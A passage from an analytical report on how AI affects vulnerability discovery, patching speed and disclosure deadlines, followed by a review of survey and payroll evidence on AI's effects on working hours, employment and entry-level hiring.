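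AI has changed who finds it worthwhile to compete for bug bounties. Suppose a project pays $500 for a genuine flaw, and a careless AI-written report has a 2% chance of describing one. The report earns $10 on average, so sending it is profitable if it costs less than that. If three people each spend half an hour reading every report, the project spends an average of 75 hours on 50 reports to find one flaw. Ending the bounty removes the incentive to send careless reports, but careful researchers also lose their pay.

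Reports have improved since then. Anthropic says maintainers have gone from receiving mostly "slop" to receiving high-quality reports, though curl's experience with Anthropic's own reports is mixed. Stenberg said in November that curl had received 45 of them. Of the 34 public ones that Garrity could examine, curl had rejected 19 as not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity, and nine were still pending. Yet outside reviewers had confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 findings they checked, or 94%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026).

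Part of the difference may come from who checks the reports. Garrity links curl's reports to a newer Anthropic service that sends a model's findings to maintainers without human review. Projects must opt in. The service's page, *OSS Scanner*, acknowledges that many projects are "already overwhelmed" and says the service suits those that can keep up. Poireault reports that Anthropic has sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked for everything. The service saves Anthropic's reviewers time by passing the checking to maintainers, who may be unpaid. Curl is also an unusually well-examined program, so its rejections may be a poor guide to other projects.

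Defenders have responded mainly by having AI write the repairs as well. In the final of a contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA in August 2025, competing AI systems found 54 of 70 flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them, taking 45 minutes on average. In October 2025, Google DeepMind said its CodeMender agent had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, with a person reviewing each one before submission. Anthropic now sends a patch or a workaround with its reports where it can.

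A maintainer who receives a finished patch still has to decide whether to trust it, because it may fix the flaw but break a feature that thousands of other programs rely on. Bono gives this as a reason defenders cannot erase the attacker's advantage by attacking their own systems with AI, since they must turn each flaw they find into a safe change.

Anthropic's figures show how much repair depends on who can approve a change. The company says it has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, where its own staff approve changes. In other people's projects, where it can only propose repairs, the confirmed total was 629. The comparison is rough, because an internal "issue" may be much smaller than a reportable vulnerability, but the same models were available for both.

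### How long defenders have

Publishing a flaw warns the people who need to repair it and also tells attackers where to look. Google's researchers attribute the rise in exploitation in 2026 mainly to faster attacks on flaws that were already public, and much less to attackers finding unknown flaws. They think attackers may find AI more useful for analysing published patches than for finding new flaws. In one case, an AI research agent found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was using it within four days of publication, and five more groups were using it within seven days.

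CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) measures the delay for 332 flaws that attackers exploited between late 2024 and mid-2026.

| Time from publication to first attack | Share of exploited flaws |
|---|---|
| Within a day | 36% |
| 2 to 7 days | 27% |
| 8 to 30 days | 22% |
| Longer or unclassified | 15% |

Attacks on almost two-thirds of these flaws therefore began within a week. The security company Rapid7 put the share at 71% for the third quarter of 2026 (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). The two figures don't establish a trend, because the companies watch different systems and both sell protection against the attacks they count. Both figures also exclude flaws that nobody attacks, which are the large majority.

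Installation is much slower. Verizon found that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the known exploited flaws detected in their systems, and that repairs were taking longer than before (Sultan, 2026, *Only 26% of Detected CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Fully Remediated*). Exploited flaws typically take three months to patch, according to Moody's, as reported by Infosecurity Magazine in October 2026. An organisation that took three months would still be exposed when attacks began on at least 85% of the flaws in CrowdSec's sample.

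The clearest written record of a rising standard is a change in Anthropic's deadlines for publishing software flaws. Someone who finds a flaw usually tells the maintainer privately and, by convention, waits 90 days before publishing it. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the wait to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, for reports from January 2027 onwards. The 90-day wait was based on the assumption that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw in the meantime. Anthropic says that is no longer true, because different people using similar models now often come across the same bug.

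Now that all sides can search for flaws more easily, maintainers have a third of the time to fix serious ones. A maintainer cannot go back to 90 days alone, because attackers would not wait. The policy makes some allowance for how fast people can work. Anthropic will negotiate longer deadlines for software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure, and will agree on a pace before sending one project a large batch of findings. Findings that no person has reviewed are exempt from the new deadlines.

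Data on losses don't yet show whether attackers or defenders are gaining. IBM's 2025 report on 600 breached organisations put the average cost of a breach at $4.44 million, down from $4.88 million a year earlier. Internet crime losses reported to the FBI rose 33% to $16.6 billion in 2024. The IBM figure is a cost per breach, so it can fall while the number of breaches rises. Most of the FBI's total comes from fraud, such as fake investments, which doesn't require a software flaw. Both figures predate the surge in AI-found flaws, so they are at best a baseline for measuring its effects.

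For now, AI has helped defenders most in finding flaws and attackers most in exploiting the flaws that defenders publish. The balance between them depends largely on the slowest stage, installing fixes, where the evidence suggests attackers have the advantage.

### Stronger systems and slower organisations

Trent (2026), in *How AI-Powered Attacks Are Accidentally Making Systems More Secure*, argues that constant attack is improving security. Companies have long hired testers to break into their systems, but testers are expensive and get tired. AI-equipped attackers probe all day and combine small weaknesses that a busy security team would have ignored. Even a failed attempt can show defenders a gap. Trent offers no data, but the argument fits the behaviour of large software companies. Microsoft, for example, fixed ten times its usual number of flaws in one month, and a sudden rise in careless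 programming does not explain the increase.

The benefit goes to organisations that keep good logs and have people to act on them. Trent concedes that those with weak foundations will suffer disproportionately, and that the race may raise the minimum standard for everyone without changing who has the advantage.

Medical practices, for example, might fall below that minimum. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes attacks on free software that an estimated 100,000 medical providers use to manage patients' records. VulnCheck, which had itself published many of the flaws, set up decoy copies in seven countries. Five of the flaws received CVE numbers on 8 November 2026, and attackers began exploiting them within 24 hours. Over 23 days the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks, all from 12 internet addresses, which suggests that a few attackers can try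 many targets. The decoys don't show how many real clinics lost data, but a clinic that pays a technician to visit once a month could not realistically have installed the repairs in time.

Both arguments can be right, because the software that everyone uses may be getting safer while the time users have to update it shrinks. A small organisation can avoid having to patch quickly by renting its software from a provider that installs each patch for all its customers at once. The human work then moves to the provider, which needs far fewer technicians than its customers would need in total. However, a flaw at the provider exposes all of its customers at the same time.

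### Decisions that people still make

With 100,000 new flaws a year, security teams have to choose which to fix first. Severity scores are a poor guide because many serious flaws are never attacked. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, recommends weighing evidence of exploitation, how exposed a system is and how much its failure would harm the business. For Microsoft's products, Krebs quotes advice to start with the 26 flaws on the government's list. That is sensible when staff are scarce, but the list lags behind attacks. None of the OpenEMR flaws was on it nearly four weeks after the attacks began.

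Companies also test updates before installing them, to check that other software keeps working. Krebs reports that Microsoft's huge releases put extra strain on the teams that do this. The work doesn't grow in proportion to the number of flaws, since Microsoft bundles most Windows repairs into a single monthly update. But a larger bundle can break more things, and it takes longer to find which of several hundred changes caused a fault.

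Somebody must then accept the downtime needed to install the patch. If a clinic restarts its records system one night a month, a patch that arrives on a random day waits about 15 days. Restarting every week would cut the average wait to three and a half days but would interrupt work four times as often. A large online service can update its servers one at a time without its users noticing, but a clinic with one server cannot. AI can estimate the risks of restarting and of waiting, but the clinic's manager has to choose between a certain interruption and a possible breach.

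Some attacks are now so fast that people no longer make some of these decisions. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) describes attackers shifting to attacks that run without a person directing each step, though it also promotes Google's own AI defence. Trent argues that when an attack can finish in minutes, waiting for a person to approve the response no longer works in the most dangerous cases. He would let software isolate a machine without approval when it recognises a familiar pattern, and leave unfamiliar patterns to people. People would write the rules in advance and review the software's actions afterwards, as in high-frequency trading.

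Automatic installation also carries risk. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that went live before customers had tested it, crashing about 8.5 million Windows computers. Hospitals postponed operations and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. Waiting a day to test the update on a few machines would have prevented most of that damage, but in CrowdSec's data, attacks begin within a day on more than a third of the flaws that attackers use.

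## Surveys and employment statistics

Records of lawsuits, trades and software repairs show how much work people produced, but rarely how long it took them. Surveys and payroll data measure hours and jobs. However, they group people by occupation or industry, and most occupations mix contests with ordinary work.

### Longer days or shorter ones

The American Time Use Survey asks people how they spent the previous day, in 15-minute steps. In *AI and the Extended Workday*, Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025) combined these diaries with a measure of how much ChatGPT could help with each occupation's tasks, and compared 2022 with 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. In occupations at the 75th percentile of exposure, weekly work rose by 3.75 hours more than in occupations at the 25th, and leisure fell by 3.85 hours more. This is a very large effect, because the average respondent worked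 about 35 hours a week and only a third of organisations used generative AI that year, according to a McKinsey survey the paper cites.

The survey questions different people each year, so average hours can rise without anyone working longer. Suppose five people in an occupation work 20 hours a week and five work 40, an average of 30. If two of the part-timers leave, the average rises to 32.5. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) reports that over three years, part-time work became rarer in the more exposed occupations while it grew across the economy, and that hours changed because the mix of workers and positions changed, not because individual workers worked longer. AI users report working less. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), those in professional jobs put the reduction at 2.8%, or just over an hour in a 40-hour week.

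Jiang and colleagues also tested whether competition makes the effect stronger, as the ratchet would predict. Over the full period from 2004 to 2023, people in jobs that AI complements more (again comparing the 75th percentile with the 25th) worked about 2.8 hours more a week. In industries where firms have more power over their customers, the increase was 1.55 hours smaller on one measure of that power and 0.6 hours smaller on the other, though the second difference could be due to chance.

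This is the closest any of these studies comes to testing the ratchet, but Jiang and colleagues have a different explanation. In a competitive industry, they argue, customers get most of the gains through lower prices and better products, so firms have little to share with their staff, who don't become rich enough to want more time off. Both explanations predict longer workdays where competition is strong. The measures of competition also include price competition, in which a firm can win customers by charging less instead of doing more.

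Workers' bargaining power seems to matter more. Hours increased by 2.9 fewer where employers struggled to keep staff. Surveillance is another possible cause. Among employees whose jobs can be done from home, those more exposed to AI monitoring worked about 2.2 hours more a week after 2020. The self-employed, who have no boss to monitor them, showed no such increase.

From April to December 2025, Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye studied how AI changed work at an American technology firm with about 200 employees, observing it two days a week and conducting about 40 interviews, according to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?* Laura Counts of UC Berkeley's business school reports that employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and spread their work over more of the day, often without being asked. Willison (2026), in *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*,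 quotes the researchers' description of people who wrote code by hand while AI wrote another version, and revived tasks they had long put off.

These employees put the time they saved into more work, which the ratchet depends on. But a study of one company can't show whether they did so because of rivals. They may have taken on more simply because AI made it feel manageable.

Computer logs show a similar pattern at another company. After adopting AI, its developers were active on 15.2 days a month, up from 14.1, and the share of their activity outside their usual hours rose from 7% to 11%, according to *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026). These figures overstate the change in hours, because a developer who submits more code leaves more timestamps even if the working day stays the same length.

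### What people do with the time they save

Denmark has the best records for following individual workers. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 people in 11 exposed occupations in late 2024 and linked their answers to official data on pay and hours. They compared people who used AI chatbots with similar people who didn't, before and after ChatGPT's release. By December 2024, chatbots had made no detectable difference to average earnings or recorded hours, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%. The same was true of daily users and of people who said they had become much more productive.

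In the survey, 85% of chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other job tasks, and about 30% spent more time on the task where they had saved it. Fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure. The survey didn't ask whether they were competing with anyone. Official statistics on hours can also miss unpaid evening work, where the effect of rising standards might first appear among salaried staff.

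About 8% of chatbot users had taken on entirely new tasks where employers did nothing to promote AI, compared with about 17% where employers promoted it. Roughly 42% of the new AI-related tasks involved producing content, such as a marketer prompting a chatbot for product descriptions. About 35% involved reviewing AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance, and about 26% involved fitting the tools into the workplace, such as legal professionals writing policies on how their organisations could use AI.

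AI also created work for people who had never used it. About 4% of non-users reported new workloads. Among teachers who didn't use AI, the figure was 10%, mostly because they had to monitor and respond to their students' use of it. Like an employer reading AI-written cover letters, a teacher who has to detect AI-written homework takes on extra work judging it without having saved any time. That work could disappear if schools replaced homework with supervised tests.

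### What employers report

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. Executives are useful respondents because they know how many people their firms employ and why they hire. They were unpaid, and central banks recruited most of them, which helps to keep out people posing as executives. Although 69% of firms used AI, over 90% of the executives said it had not affected employment at their firm in the past three years, and 89% saw no effect on sales per employee.

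Rising quality standards would produce the same survey answers. If two rival firms both use AI to write better bids for the same contracts, neither wins more work, so sales and staffing at both firms can stay the same. But firms that hardly use AI would also give these answers, and the executives surveyed used it for only an hour and a half a week on average.

Over the next three years, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and to cut employment by 0.7%. A little over half of the productivity gain would therefore go to more output and the rest to fewer jobs. Employees expected AI to raise employment by 0.5%.

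Later surveys of American firms also show small effects so far, though more firms are planning cuts. Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI*, asked about hiring in March 2026. Fortune (2026) reports on a survey of 750 chief financial officers, and American Banker's *Bankers say AI is not eating jobs, yet* (2026) reports on one of 206 bank executives.

| Survey | Effect so far | Expected effect |
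|---|---|---|
| Yotzov and colleagues, four countries | Over 90% report none on employment | 0.7% fewer jobs over three years |
| Barrero and colleagues, US firms | Not asked in this round | Over 12 months, hiring needs fall 0.8% for graduates and 1.1% for others |
| Fortune, US finance chiefs | About 55,000 layoffs blamed on AI in 2025 | 0.4% of jobs lost in 2026, about 502,000 |
| American Banker, US banks | 3% report staff cuts | At large national banks, 33% of executives expect cuts within a year |

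Surveys of existing firms leave out the jobs that new firms create, and they can miss hires that never happened. TechInformed's *Is AI actually replacing workers, or just changing what they do?* describes a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis in which an accounting firm said AI had raised its capacity by 30% to 40%, so it needed to expand less than planned. Nobody lost a job there, but the firm used part of the gain to hire fewer people.

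Other firms say they use AI mainly to grow. In Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues' *AI, Productivity, and Work* (2026), executives report gains that come mostly from innovation and higher demand, and less from cutting costs. The measured gains lag behind the ones they perceive. Competition may explain this gap, if each firm feels more capable while its rivals' improvements cancel out the results. Sales may also take time to catch up with better products.

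Spending on AI is still small compared with pay. According to Barrero and colleagues, American firms spent $1,358 per employee on AI in 2025 and planned to spend $2,068 in 2026, though more than half expected to spend $200 or less. If an employee costs $100,000 a year, $2,068 is about 2% of combined spending on pay and AI. In professional and business services, which include law and advertising, the planned figure was $3,470, or just over 3%. On these figures, the human share of combined spending has barely fallen, but it could fall quickly because firms in that sector planned to increase AI spending by 74% in a year.

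### Young workers in exposed jobs

The clearest sign of lost work is among people starting their careers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, use payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. They find no economy-wide loss of jobs, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed ones. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

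*The Capability Transfer* (2026) reports that from November 2022 to June 2026, young people's employment fell by 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by 10% in the other three. The gap comes mainly from reduced hiring and is concentrated where AI mostly replaces human tasks. Where AI mostly complements people, employment is flat or rising. Base pay has hardly adjusted.

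If rising standards were creating plenty of work for everyone, firms should still want juniors. Many entry-level finance jobs consist of gathering and processing information, and *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) notes that a firm whose juniors work faster can either run smaller teams or keep teams the same size and do deeper analysis. It does not settle which response is more common. The national figures suggest that many firms are hiring fewer juniors, but they combine finance with occupations such as customer service, where there is usually no rival to outdo.

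Higher interest rates may also have reduced hiring. Rates rose sharply in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, and firms that expect to grow more slowly often stop hiring before they dismiss anyone. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that interest rates affect overall employment but do not seem to explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more in exposed jobs. The gap remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations. However, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* acknowledges that the pattern weakens after controlling for education and is stronger in its payroll sample than in national surveys, and that some of the divergence began before generative AI. According to *The Capability Transfer*, the European Central Bank and the OECD attribute most of the weakness in youth employment to a cooling economy and a long-standing skills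 mismatch.

Three studies make the picture less alarming:

- In France, permanent hires of young people have fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but fewer contracts have ended too. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in *Generative AI*, a Banque de France study from October 2026, find no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.
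- In Denmark, early-career employment also fell in exposed occupations, but Humlum and Vestergaard found that it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots.
- In the United States, unemployment among recent graduates did not jump in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers, according to Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't searching for one did not change this.

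The American findings are compatible, because a graduate who can't get a job as a programmer and takes one in a shop is employed but doesn't count towards employment in the exposed occupation.

### Why a contest is hard to see in these data

Job titles don't separate competitive work from other work, which is the distinction that matters most here. Lawyers may fight lawsuits or draft wills, financial analysts may try to beat the market or prepare their own company's budget, and marketing staff compete for customers but also update product pages. Security analysts do face opponents, but official statistics don't include the attackers' working hours. A rise or fall since 2022 in the number of people in any of these jobs, or in paralegal jobs, therefore can't by itself show whether a ratchet of rising standards is at work. Paralegal jobs also grew during the earlier boom in discovery software,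 but nobody could say how many there would have been without it.

In the Danish records, none of the three groups of legal professionals, marketing professionals and financial advisers showed a significant effect on earnings or hours by the end of 2024. Billable hours at the largest American law firms also stayed nearly flat in 2025. Neither result suggests a surge of human work in the parts of these jobs that are contests, though a fall in other parts could hide one.

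Comparing adopters with non-adopters creates another problem, because in a contest one side's AI changes what the other side does. In the earlier model of the human share, with an elasticity of substitution of 1, both sides reduce human work equally when only one gets cheaper AI, so comparing them would show no difference. Once both had the cheaper AI, there would be no non-adopter to compare. Humlum and Vestergaard's estimates are convincing evidence that chatbot users have not pulled ahead of or fallen behind similar colleagues, but they can't rule out a change that affects everyone.

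Jiang and colleagues' diaries end in 2023 and the Danish records in 2024, before AI agents could complete long assignments. Even data from 2026 may be too early. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) cites research that found about 20% more start-ups in industries with more AI-exposed tasks, which would mean more rivals in some contests. But in official data up to early 2026, more exposed industries had neither larger job gains from new workplaces nor larger job losses at existing ones.

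### What a proper test would need

A test would have to follow the same people over time and record all their working hours, including unpaid ones. It would also have to compare contests with other work inside the same firms, and identify which rivals had AI and when they got it. Litigation is a good candidate because court dockets name the lawyers on both sides and show how many documents they file.

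Suppose a company that sells a legal AI tool introduces it in one court district after another, in random order, and first to only some of the firms in each district. Researchers then track the hours that litigators spend on a case and that their colleagues spend on a will. If both took 40 hours before, the model with an elasticity of 1 and a tenfold fall in the price of AI work makes these predictions:

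| Who has the tool | Hours per side on a lawsuit | Hours on a will |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40 | 40 |
| One side's firm | 29 | 13 at that firm |
| Both sides' firms | 40 | 13 |

The return from 29 hours to 40 would be the evidence that rising standards keep people at work. With an elasticity of 2, the first firm's litigators would drop to about 4 hours and recover only to about 7 when the other side adopted AI. The standard would rise in that case too, so the researchers would need to measure the filings as well as the hours. They would also need to measure the time lawyers spend writing, checking and deciding separately, since a return to 40 hours could consist almost entirely of checking.

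Random order is important because firms that buy AI early may already have too much work. The trial would also have to last long enough for clients to renegotiate fees and for firms to change how many juniors they hire. Even then, it would measure the effect of only one generation of tools, and later tools that needed less checking could change the result.
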